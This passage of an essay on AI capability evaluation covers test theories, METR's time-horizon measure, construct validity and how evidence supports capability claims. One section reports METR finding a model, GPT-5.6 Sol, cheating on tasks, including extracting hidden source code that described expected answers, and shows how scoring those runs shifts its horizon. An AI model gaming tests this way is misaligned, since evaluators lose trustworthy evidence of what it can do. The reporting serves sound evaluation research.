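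Now imagine that this training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could ever make the model produce hate speech. The model might still succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it can produce hate speech. Philosophers have raised the same objection to conditional accounts of human ability. Harding and Sharadin offer a revised account from Mandelkern and colleagues: a person can do something if trying some action practically available to her would typically lead to her doing it. This account also implies that a nervous dancer can dance if she flails whenever she tries to dance but dances well when she tries only to follow the music.

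Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that amounts to that action. The perfectly trained model would then lack the capability, because nothing it is at all likely to do leads to hate speech. Philosophers still dispute this fix. It also complicates AI testing, because if availability depends on what a model is likely to do, capability is no longer fully separate from propensity.

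When a model uses tools, we have to decide which system has the capability. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes in a sequence of text and scores each possible next piece. They treat everything else, including prompts, tools and the method of choosing words, as background conditions. Under a literal reading of their definition, a model can multiply very large numbers if it can do so with a calculator. They avoid the oddest results by treating especially complex surrounding software as part of a new model, but they consider the boundary between a model and its background conditions largely a matter of convention.

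A tester can avoid ambiguity about what has a capability by naming the whole system. For example, a model may be able to multiply certain numbers only when it has a calculator. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes this information in a scheme for describing evaluations, which covers the model's version, whether it has had further training, and its settings, tools and computing budget. Distinguishing the model from the whole system also helps when an addition removes a capability. A perfect filter on a model's outputs would stop the system from producing malicious software, but the model itself could still write it.

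On Harding and Sharadin's account, having a capability requires succeeding reliably, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts generally lacks it. They give the example of an imaginary model that picks all its text at random. It has some chance of producing a correct proof, but we would not say that it can prove theorems. How much reliability to require depends on the capability, and for a harmful one even a single success may be a concern.

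The verdict can also change if somebody has a cheap way to recognise success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

and in 5,000 attempts it is over 99%. Such a model is useless to a programmer who needs its first answer to work. If she adds a program that tests every answer and keeps one that works, the combined system is reliable, though expensive to run. A capability claim therefore has to state how many attempts it allows. It also has to say what "once in a thousand" describes. A model might solve one task in a thousand every time, or solve each task once in a thousand attempts, and repetition helps only in the second case.

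### Three theories behind a score

Harding and Sharadin define when a model has a capability, but testers usually want to report how much of it the model has. Jo and Wilson argue that every score presupposes a theory of capability, and they describe several theories that researchers developed for testing people.

A plain average belongs to classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century:

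$$\phi=\theta+\epsilon$$

Here $\phi$ is the observed score, $\theta$ is the true score, and $\epsilon$ is random error that averages zero and is unrelated to $\theta$. If someone took many equivalent versions of a test, the errors would cancel out and their average score would approach $\theta$. In this theory, capability is expected performance on this kind of test, and every question counts equally.

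Item response theory instead treats ability as a latent quantity that makes correct answers more or less likely. In its common one-dimensional form, the probability of a correct answer to question $i$ is

$$\Pr(\phi_i=1\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

where $\theta$ is now the ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty and $a_i$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Take a question of difficulty 0 and two models with abilities of 1 and −1. If the discrimination is 1, they have a 73% and a 27% chance of answering correctly. If it is 3, their chances are 95% and 5%, so the answer says much more about which model is better.

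In this theory, two models with the same accuracy can have different abilities. If every question has a discrimination of 1, a model that gets 73% has an ability of about 1 when the questions have difficulty 0, and about 2 when they have difficulty 1. Even on the same questions, two models with equal marks can get different ability estimates if one earned its marks on more discriminating questions. The theory also lets testers choose each question to suit their current estimate of ability, as many adaptive school tests do, so they need fewer questions.

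Skill-mastery models, which psychologists call cognitive diagnostic models, replace the single ability with a list of skills that the test-taker has or lacks. Jo and Wilson's example is the sum 3 + 4 − 1, which requires addition and subtraction. In one common version,

$$\Pr(\text{correct on item } i)=\begin{cases}1-s_i & \text{with every required skill}\\ g_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s_i$ is the chance of a slip and $g_i$ the chance of a lucky guess. With a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%, a model that can add but not subtract has a 20% chance of getting the sum right. Another version assumes that any one of the listed skills is enough, as when a problem has several methods of solution, and there the same model would have a 90% chance. The evaluator has to decide which skills each question requires and how they combine. A more elaborate relative, the Bayesian network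 skill model, also lets some skills depend on others.

### Errors that don't cancel out

These theories treat whatever ability leaves unexplained as random error. That is fairly reasonable for people. A student who misreads a question today will probably misread a different one tomorrow. But if a certain format confuses a language model, it may do so throughout the test and again whenever anyone repeats it. Jo and Wilson therefore add terms for systematic shifts:

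$$\phi_i=\theta_i+s(x_i)+r(h)+g(c)+\dots+\epsilon_i$$

The term $s(x_i)$ is the effect of the wording of question $i$, $r(h)$ is the effect of settings such as temperature, and $g(c)$ is the effect of context, including any standing instructions to the model. The dots stand for any other influences.

Adding questions does not remove these shifts. If an answer format lowers a model's score by six points on every question, a test with 10,000 questions will give a very precise score that is six points too low. The evaluator also cannot subtract the shift afterwards, because she sees only the sum of the terms.

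Jo and Wilson assume that the effects of wording average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question. An evaluator could then estimate $\theta_i$ by rephrasing the question many times and averaging the model's scores. This assumption largely defines capability, because it makes $\theta_i$ the model's average performance over natural phrasings. Nobody knows the true mix of phrasings, however, and if the evaluator's rephrasings are unrepresentative, using more of them won't remove the bias from her estimate.

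Suppose a model scores 90% with its best prompt and 60% on average across phrasings. Harding and Sharadin would judge its capability by the 90%, provided the prompt did not give the answers away, and they recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each one best. Jo and Wilson's version of classical test theory would use the 60%. A safety tester worried about skilled attackers has reason to prefer the best-prompt score, while a company whose customers write their own prompts has reason to prefer the average.

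### Seven models under four theories

Jo and Wilson tested how much the choice of theory matters. They gave seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families eight tasks, four from BIG-Bench Hard and four from LMEntry. The BIG-Bench Hard tasks included spotting sarcasm and recommending films, while LMEntry has elementary language tasks such as choosing the longer of two words. They asked each question in 20 phrasings and also varied the order of multiple-choice answers.

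The benchmark's original wording gave scores up to 15 points above or below the average over phrasings, depending on the model. On a rhyming task, it gave one Llama model a score below its average, and a Qwen and a Gemma model scores above theirs. On a test of causal judgement, two smaller models scored higher than larger ones from the same families with the original wording, but lower when scores were averaged over phrasings. Jo and Wilson separately tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Its scores were generally less sensitive to phrasing but still shifted by up to about eight points on film recommendations.

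Rephrasing a question can accidentally change its answer. In Jo and Wilson's sample from the rhyming task, the original question is whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare". The rephrased version, perhaps through a misprint, has "bear" instead of "beer", so both answers are correct.

Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, which is reassuring for people who use benchmarks only to rank models. Item response theory also separated some models that average scores could not, with fewer questions. But one Qwen model got a lower ability score for spotting sarcasm than for checking whether any of five words belonged to a category, even though its accuracy was the same on both. Jo and Wilson explain that the category questions were harder. Their method estimates difficulty from the models' answers, so a question counts as hard if the models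 being compared tended to miss it, and a different set of models could change the ability scores.

The choice of theory mattered more for skills. In the skill-mastery model, only a lack of social reasoning could explain poor film recommendations. The Bayesian network included world knowledge as another skill that could explain these failures, and it gave markedly higher scores for social reasoning from the same answers. A report that a model is "weak at social reasoning" may therefore depend on whether the evaluator included world knowledge among the skills.

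Jo and Wilson do not claim that any of these theories is correct for AI. They propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators state what a higher score means, whether the tasks divide into skills, and which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed. They also recommend that evaluators check, where feasible, whether their conclusions hold under another plausible theory. In their own experiment, Jo and Wilson averaged over phrasings but held the settings and the context fixed. The card would make such choices easier to criticise, but evaluators would still have to justify them.

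### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent would complete half the time. Skilled people first attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. In simplified form,

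$$\Pr(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon and $\beta$ describes how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's own working time does not enter the formula, and it is usually several times shorter.

The curve resembles those used in item response theory, with human time in place of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how well that substitution works on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Outside this range, it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. A model therefore needs much less improvement to move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

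The horizon also depends on how much reliability the definition demands. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is twice GPT-5.2's at 50% reliability but only four minutes longer at 80%. The estimates are too uncertain to establish that the two models differ at either level. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, for example, runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Extending Claude Opus 4.6's curve to 99% reliability would give a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

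GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. This rate is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For many of these tasks, then, running the model again would not turn a failure into a success.

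The estimates also change with the tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Test conditions also affect the estimates. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes when the model has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. That estimate comes from a different set of tasks, so it is not directly comparable with METR's figures.

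Scoring had the largest effect. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

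| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which suits a user who wants the task done as specified and gets nothing from a run that cheats. Under Harding and Sharadin's protocol, a tester would discard the runs because their outputs were directed at passing the test rather than doing the task. But discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. Harding and Sharadin warn more generally that the fewer examples on which a model tries, the weaker the evidence about its capability. Counting cheating as success instead measures how well the model can pass by any means.

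METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. A month earlier, it had added a warning to its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Most of METR's tasks have a clear result that software can check, and METR has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of these tasks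 asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful.

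## Construct validity: whether a score measures what it names

METR defines its time horizon by the procedure for measuring it. A reader can dispute the tasks or the fitted curve, but there is no separate, unobserved "horizon" that METR might have failed to measure. By contrast, people who say that a model reasons are referring to an attribute they cannot observe directly, and they treat a test score as a sign of it. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct.

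A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity" in the early 1950s, while working out what test makers should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, set out the idea in full in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They explain that some tests don't need construct validation. An employer may not care what a test with wooden blocks measures, as long as it predicts who will do the job well. A spelling test mainly needs a fair sample of the words that pupils should know. Construct validation becomes necessary when no outcome or pool of questions fully defines the attribute being measured. Reasoning is such an attribute, because there is no agreed list of all reasoning problems and no outcome that proves a model has reasoned.

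Since then, psychologists have developed three influential accounts of what makes a measure valid. Cronbach and Meehl look for a network of successful predictions. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane look for a sound argument for using the score as intended. Denny Borsboom looks for an attribute that causes the scores.

### Cronbach and Meehl's network

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. If a psychologist only wants to predict sweating, that correlation is all she needs. If she says the test measures proneness to anxiety, she has to address rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also take the news badly.

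So she works out what else ought to be true. In the example, the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt his thinking. Anxiety would explain both results better than ambition. The scores have almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, although a test of ambition should correlate with these.

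Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws behind such predictions a nomological network. The laws, which may be exact or statistical, link constructs to one another and to things people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. A measure is valid to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

Validity is therefore a matter of degree, and correlations can sometimes put limits on it. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. Suppose a psychologist defines creativity as independent of knowledge, but her creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least $0.40^2=16\%$ of the reliable variance in her test has nothing to do with creativity, which leaves at most 84% that does. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, a lower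 bound for the creative share is $0.60^2=36\%$, though this is tentative because the test and the puzzle might share something other than creativity.

On this account, a reasoning benchmark is valid if models that do well on it also do well at the tasks the theory links to reasoning, and if their scores are largely unrelated to whatever the theory treats as separate. Cronbach and Meehl note that if coaching raises pupils' test scores but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. A developer who trains a model on benchmark-style puzzles can likewise check whether it also improves at other tasks.

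### Messick and Kane's argument

Messick and Kane treat validity as a property of what somebody concludes from a score or does with it, not of the test itself. In Kane's version, as Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the user of a score first writes down the intended conclusion and every assumption needed to reach it, then gathers evidence for and against each assumption. Kane compares the steps in the argument to the spans of a bridge, where one failure can make the crossing impossible.

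A law firm might want a model to look for contradictions in contracts because the model scored 90% on a benchmark of logic puzzles. The firm assumes that the model would do as well on new puzzles, that it would still do well when the premises are buried in legal prose, that the puzzles call for the same reasoning as contracts do, and that the firm can tolerate the remaining errors. Better error bars would help only with the first assumption. If the model reasons well but is still too unreliable for the job, the interpretation of the score is valid but the proposed use is not.

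Messick counted even the ethical consequences of using a score as part of validity. Critics, including Borsboom, object that this makes the concept so broad that nobody can tell where to look to establish it.

### Borsboom's cause

Borsboom and his colleagues proposed a simpler definition in 2004. A test measures an attribute validly if the attribute exists and if variation in it causes variation in the scores. A mercury thermometer qualifies because heat makes mercury expand.

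On this view, even a strong correlation is not enough to make a test valid. Among children of different ages, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Tape measure readings would therefore fit many of the predictions made for vocabulary test scores, but a tape measure doesn't measure vocabulary, because vocabulary doesn't make children taller.

A reasoning benchmark would be valid only if models differed in their ability to reason and those differences caused the differences in their scores. If some models score higher because they have memorised more puzzles of the same kind, the benchmark is not a valid measure of reasoning, even if its scores correlate well with those on every other reasoning test.

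### Freiesleben's case for the network

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers on language models should adopt Cronbach and Meehl's account. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who hear that a model "reasons" expect of it what they would expect of a person who reasons well, including success on other tasks and related abilities. Researchers who use the word therefore have to say what it means and check that it fits.
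2. Borsboom's account requires reasoning to exist inside the model, and nobody has shown that it does.
3. Messick and Kane explain how to defend a conclusion from a score but offer little help in saying what reasoning is.
4. A network gives "reasoning" a meaning through its relations to tasks and other capabilities, and makes no assumption about what exists inside the model.

He concludes that the network suits current research best of the three. If researchers come to understand AI capabilities better and turn to the legal and ethical uses of scores, he thinks they should add ideas from Messick and Kane.

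For reasoning, Freiesleben would begin with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It rests largely on factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated test scores. The theory arranges abilities in three levels, or strata. In Freiesleben's version they look like this:

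| Stratum | What it contains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| III | A general factor, $g$ | – |
| II | Broad capabilities | Reasoning, working memory, processing speed, visual processing, long-term retrieval |
| I | Narrow tasks | Continuing a number sequence, logical syllogisms, multistep planning |

The general factor, $g$, accounts for the tendency of people who do well in one broad capability to do well in the others. Psychologists still dispute whether $g$ is a real thing or only a convenient summary, but Freiesleben needs only the pattern of correlations.

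Benchmark makers would write down the network before writing any questions. They would then build a benchmark for each narrow task and check that its items represent the task, that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task, and that it predicts any practical skill it stands in for, such as filling in tax forms. A model's reasoning score would be a weighted average of its scores on these tasks. A benchmark of only olympiad problems would leave out much of reasoning, a fault psychologists call construct underrepresentation.

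Finally, the benchmark makers would test many models and check whether the correlations between their scores match the network. Reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores (convergent validity) and be unrelated to scores for something separate in the theory, such as emotional intelligence in Freiesleben's example (discriminant validity). If the correlations don't match the network, either a benchmark or the network has to change.

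### Objections to Freiesleben's argument

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes human cognitive abilities, and Freiesleben admits that its structure may not carry over to language models. He cites studies in which models scored extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which does not fit the theory. He would suspect the benchmarks first, since AI researchers are only beginning to validate them properly, but he accepts that the network may need revision.

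However, revising the network changes what "reasoning" means, because a network account defines a term by its relations. Freiesleben started with the human theory to keep the technical meaning close to what people ordinarily understand. If researchers alter the network to fit the models, they can still say that a model reasons, but they would have to tell readers which of the usual expectations no longer apply. Otherwise the word would mislead readers in the way he wants to prevent.

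Correlations between abilities also depend on which models are in the sample. If a leaderboard includes both very small and very large models, the large ones will score higher on almost everything, so nearly all abilities will appear correlated. Among a few leading models of similar size, the same correlations might be much weaker.

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, might support Borsboom's account by finding the attribute it requires. According to Freiesleben, it has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. To do the same for reasoning, researchers would have to find a mechanism that contributes to syllogisms, sequences and planning, and show that interfering with it damages all three. They would also have to show that differences in this mechanism between models explain the differences in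 their scores. Freiesleben is right that nobody should assume such a result. But his premise describes the evidence in early 2026, and it might stop being true for addition long before it does for reasoning.

Without such a mechanism, a supporter of Borsboom could say that benchmarks do not measure capabilities at all. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because capability terms help people describe and predict what models do. The supporter could instead identify a capability with the behaviour itself, but this would leave only statistical associations between behaviours, much as in a network, because doing well on reasoning tasks does not cause a model to do well on, say, tests of inferring what other people believe.

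Borsboom also doubts that a network can give a psychological term a definite meaning, because few such terms have a unique place in one. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are sparse because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas running a language model on more benchmarks is easy. This is a real advantage, but further benchmarks of the same sort would not distinguish reasoning from knowledge if the two had the same correlations with everything else.

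The weakest premise concerns Kane. Freiesleben himself reports that, in Kane's view, conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a network to support them. Freiesleben and Zezulka build on Kane's account and list several ways to supply the missing theory, including networks, theories of mental processes and causal models. A follower of Kane could therefore carry out Freiesleben's whole procedure as one part of a longer argument. The two approaches differ mainly in where they start. Freiesleben's argument shows that a claim about reasoning needs some theory of reasoning, but "requires" in his title is a stronger claim.

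Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have used networks to quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended. As a result, he says, nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

### What benchmark makers report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how far AI researchers check what their benchmarks measure. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024 and had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark. Reasoning was one of the most common subjects, at 18.5%.

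Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Even this last figure is generous, because it includes papers that pointed to their use of real coding tasks or suggested that their design better captured what users want. These reasons are relevant, but they fall far short of what Cronbach and Meehl had in mind. Only 35.2% of papers compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, which is the minimum needed to check convergent validity.

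The percentages are also somewhat rough. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference, so it may not describe the tests that feature most in product announcements.

Bean and colleagues give an example of how a benchmark can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. The AIME mathematics contest forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on AIME problems therefore doesn't predict how well it would do with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

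Bean and colleagues' main worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that its makers recommended for probing informal reasoning. A model can fail a problem because it misreads the text or makes an arithmetic error, and neither is quite a failure of reasoning. Models also did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about extending the results to logical reasoning in general.

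### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

A check of convergent and discriminant validity needs scores from many models on many tests. Psychologists since 1959 have preferred a design in which they measure several constructs by several methods, because two tests can agree simply by sharing a method. Invented correlations for AI benchmarks show what to look for:

| Pair of benchmarks | If scores follow the construct | If scores follow the format |
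|---|---:|---:|
| Reasoning (multiple choice) and reasoning (written answers) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Reasoning (multiple choice) and knowledge (multiple choice) | 0.3 | 0.8 |

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* adapted this design to existing benchmarks in September 2026. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety concepts such as bias and refusal. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

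Benchmarks with the same capability label generally agreed with one another, but reasoning benchmarks often agreed just as well with knowledge benchmarks. Only summarisation was distinct from the other capability labels.

The researchers confirmed this on individual questions, using item response theory. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether giving a model a separate ability for each benchmark predicted its held-out answers better than giving it one ability for both. They measured prediction by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Separate abilities improved the AUC by an average of 0.011 when one benchmark was for reasoning and the other for knowledge, and by 0.016 when both were for reasoning. By this measure, reasoning benchmarks differ from knowledge benchmarks no more than they differ from one another.

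This result weakens the case for reading those scores as measures of reasoning in particular, but it does not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model. The open models among the 53 ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and the researchers did not remove the effect of overall ability, which might dominate everything else. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory also predicts that broad capabilities will correlate. A fairer test, which the researchers suggest for future work, would remove the effect of overall ability and check whether scores on the reasoning benchmarks still correlate with each other.

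Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Rankings on different benchmarks for bias, refusal or safety detection often had near-zero or negative correlations. This may be because of poor measurement, or because a word such as "bias" covers several things, in which case we shouldn't expect a single score to sum them up.

For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks together, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. One refusal benchmark with multiple-choice questions, for example, resembled other multiple-choice tests more than it resembled refusal benchmarks with free answers. When the researchers classified format only by whether a language model graded the benchmark, a shared concept no longer helped to predict similarity.

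They also looked at individual benchmarks that seemed mislabeled. BBQ tests for social bias with questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average difference in correlation was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet AI companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

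Some benchmarks have done well on construct validity. Researchers created over-refusal tests to check whether models turn down harmless requests, a fault that refusal tests would miss. Their theory predicted that, if the tests worked, models that refuse more harmful requests would tend to refuse more harmless ones too, and they did. Nobody has yet offered such a specific prediction for most reasoning benchmarks.

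### Requirements for a scientific claim

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) gives officials a short procedure for judging capability claims. They should first decide whether the claim concerns a criterion, which testers can measure directly, or a construct, then state the claim exactly and look for evidence that matches it. Accuracy in arithmetic may support the claim that someone can use a model as a calculator, but it is weak evidence that the model is intelligent.

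The brief applies this to GPQA, a respected set of multiple-choice science questions that people often cite as proof of reasoning. It also denies that solving olympiad problems would show expert-level mathematical reasoning, which it says also requires common sense, adaptability and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. This is plausible, but someone with a narrower idea of mathematical reasoning could disagree. Cronbach and Meehl foresaw such disputes. If one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks and another includes suppressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test is valid and the other that it isn't. They concluded that public validation is impossible unless the users of a construct accept substantially the same network.

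Freiesleben and Zezulka go into more detail. They write a scientific inference from benchmark scores as

$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$$

where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models, $A$ the additional assumptions and $I$ the conclusion. The assumptions depend on what somebody wants to conclude:

| Conclusion | Conditions that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model would score the same on new items from the same source | The items are independent of the model, randomly drawn and numerous enough |
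| It would score the same on other benchmarks for the task | Performance is stable across related problems and data, and the score is informative about other ways of scoring |
| It performs this well at the task in general | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, represents its range and counts the right things as success |
| Somebody should use it for a given purpose | The rule for deciding reflects the costs and benefits, treats groups fairly and has no harmful side effects |

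Their main case is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what a photograph shows. Between 2010 and 2015, the best reported error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. Tests on other images help show whether computers became much better at classifying images. Models did about 11 to 14% worse on a rebuilt test set, but their ranking held, and it largely held on other image benchmarks too.

ImageNet allowed five guesses per image because about a fifth of the images had more than one plausible label. This rule could reward the less sensible set of guesses. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a model that guessed "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would get full marks, while one that named two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and two things in the street behind the dog would fail. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better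 at image classification, but not claims about how often they will be wrong outside the benchmark.

Low scores need to be interpreted with the same care. In 2017, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, using data from a survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and lower for the other outcomes. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only that such outcomes are hard to predict from the data usually available, not that they are unpredictable. The survey had nearly 13,000 variables, a great many for so few families, and it still missed important factors. Researchers who later interviewed some of the families met a girl whose good grades owed much to a strong network of people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded.

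For a construct such as reasoning, Freiesleben and Zezulka add two requirements: a plausible theory of what reasoning is and how it relates to other constructs, and test items that represent the observable skills the theory connects with it. The theory must also be tested before it can support a conclusion. They warn against simply giving language models tests designed for people, and doubt that anyone yet knows how to compare the workings of a language model with human thought.

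Much of this checking requires each model's answer to each question, which benchmark makers rarely publish in a usable form. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should publish these answers whenever law and ethics permit. An average score doesn't show whether a few faulty questions or a shortcut made it high. To show that sharing is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million answers by 444 models to over 160,000 questions. With such data, outsiders can look for questions on which better models do worse than weaker ones, or test whether a single ability can explain the answers to a whole benchmark.

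## When a result supports a claim: rival explanations and severe tests

A model that scores 90% on a reasoning benchmark may be able to solve new problems of the same kind. Or it may have been trained on very similar problems, or have learned a shortcut that happens to give the right answers. The score is good evidence of problem-solving only if it would have been less likely under these other explanations.

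There are two main accounts of when a result supports a claim. Bayesians compare how probable the result would be under each explanation. The philosopher Deborah Mayo asks whether the test would probably have shown that the claim was false if it was.

### Likelihood ratios

On the Bayesian account, a result supports one claim over another if the result was more probable under that claim. The likelihood ratio says how much more probable. In an invented case, a model that can solve new problems has a probability of 0.8 of scoring about 90%, and a model that can't, but has seen similar problems, has a probability of 0.6. The ratio is

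$$\frac{0.8}{0.6}\approx1.3$$

so the score hardly favours either explanation. Now the testers write fresh problems, unlike any in the training data, and the model scores 90% again. If it had been relying on familiar problems, the probability of this might be only 0.1, which gives a ratio of 8.

Bayes' theorem turns the ratio into a change of opinion. Write $N$ for "can solve new problems", $S$ for "has only seen similar ones" and $x$ for the result:

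$$\frac{\Pr(N\mid x)}{\Pr(S\mid x)}=\frac{\Pr(N)}{\Pr(S)}\times\frac{\Pr(x\mid N)}{\Pr(x\mid S)}$$

Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely, and the only ones possible, would be 57% confident in $N$ after the original test alone, or 89% confident after the fresh test alone. A sceptic who began at 10% would reach 13% after the original test or 47% after the fresh one.

Statisticians often use a more general version, the Bayes factor, which can compare claims that cover a range of values by averaging over the range. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) reproduces a conventional scale on which a factor between 1 and 3 counts as "anecdotal" evidence, 3 to 10 as moderate, 10 to 30 as strong and over 100 as extreme. On this scale, even the fresh problems in the invented case provide only moderate evidence.

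A successful prediction adds more support to a claim if the prediction was specific. Van Dongen and colleagues borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which one forecaster predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month and another names the days. There are 4,060 ways to pick three days from a thirty-day month, so the second forecaster is much more impressive if she is right. In the same way, matching results add more support to "this system solves mazes up to ten squares wide and no wider" than to "this system is good at mazes".

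### Mayo's severity requirement

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for data to count as evidence for a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the test must have had a high probability of producing data that agreed less well if the claim were false. She calls that probability the severity with which the claim has passed the test.

For a claim about a success rate, anyone can calculate it. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 randomly drawn questions correctly, and the claim is that its true rate is above 80%. Assume that the claim is only just false, so that the true rate is exactly 80%, and work out the chance of a score below the one observed. By the normal approximation,

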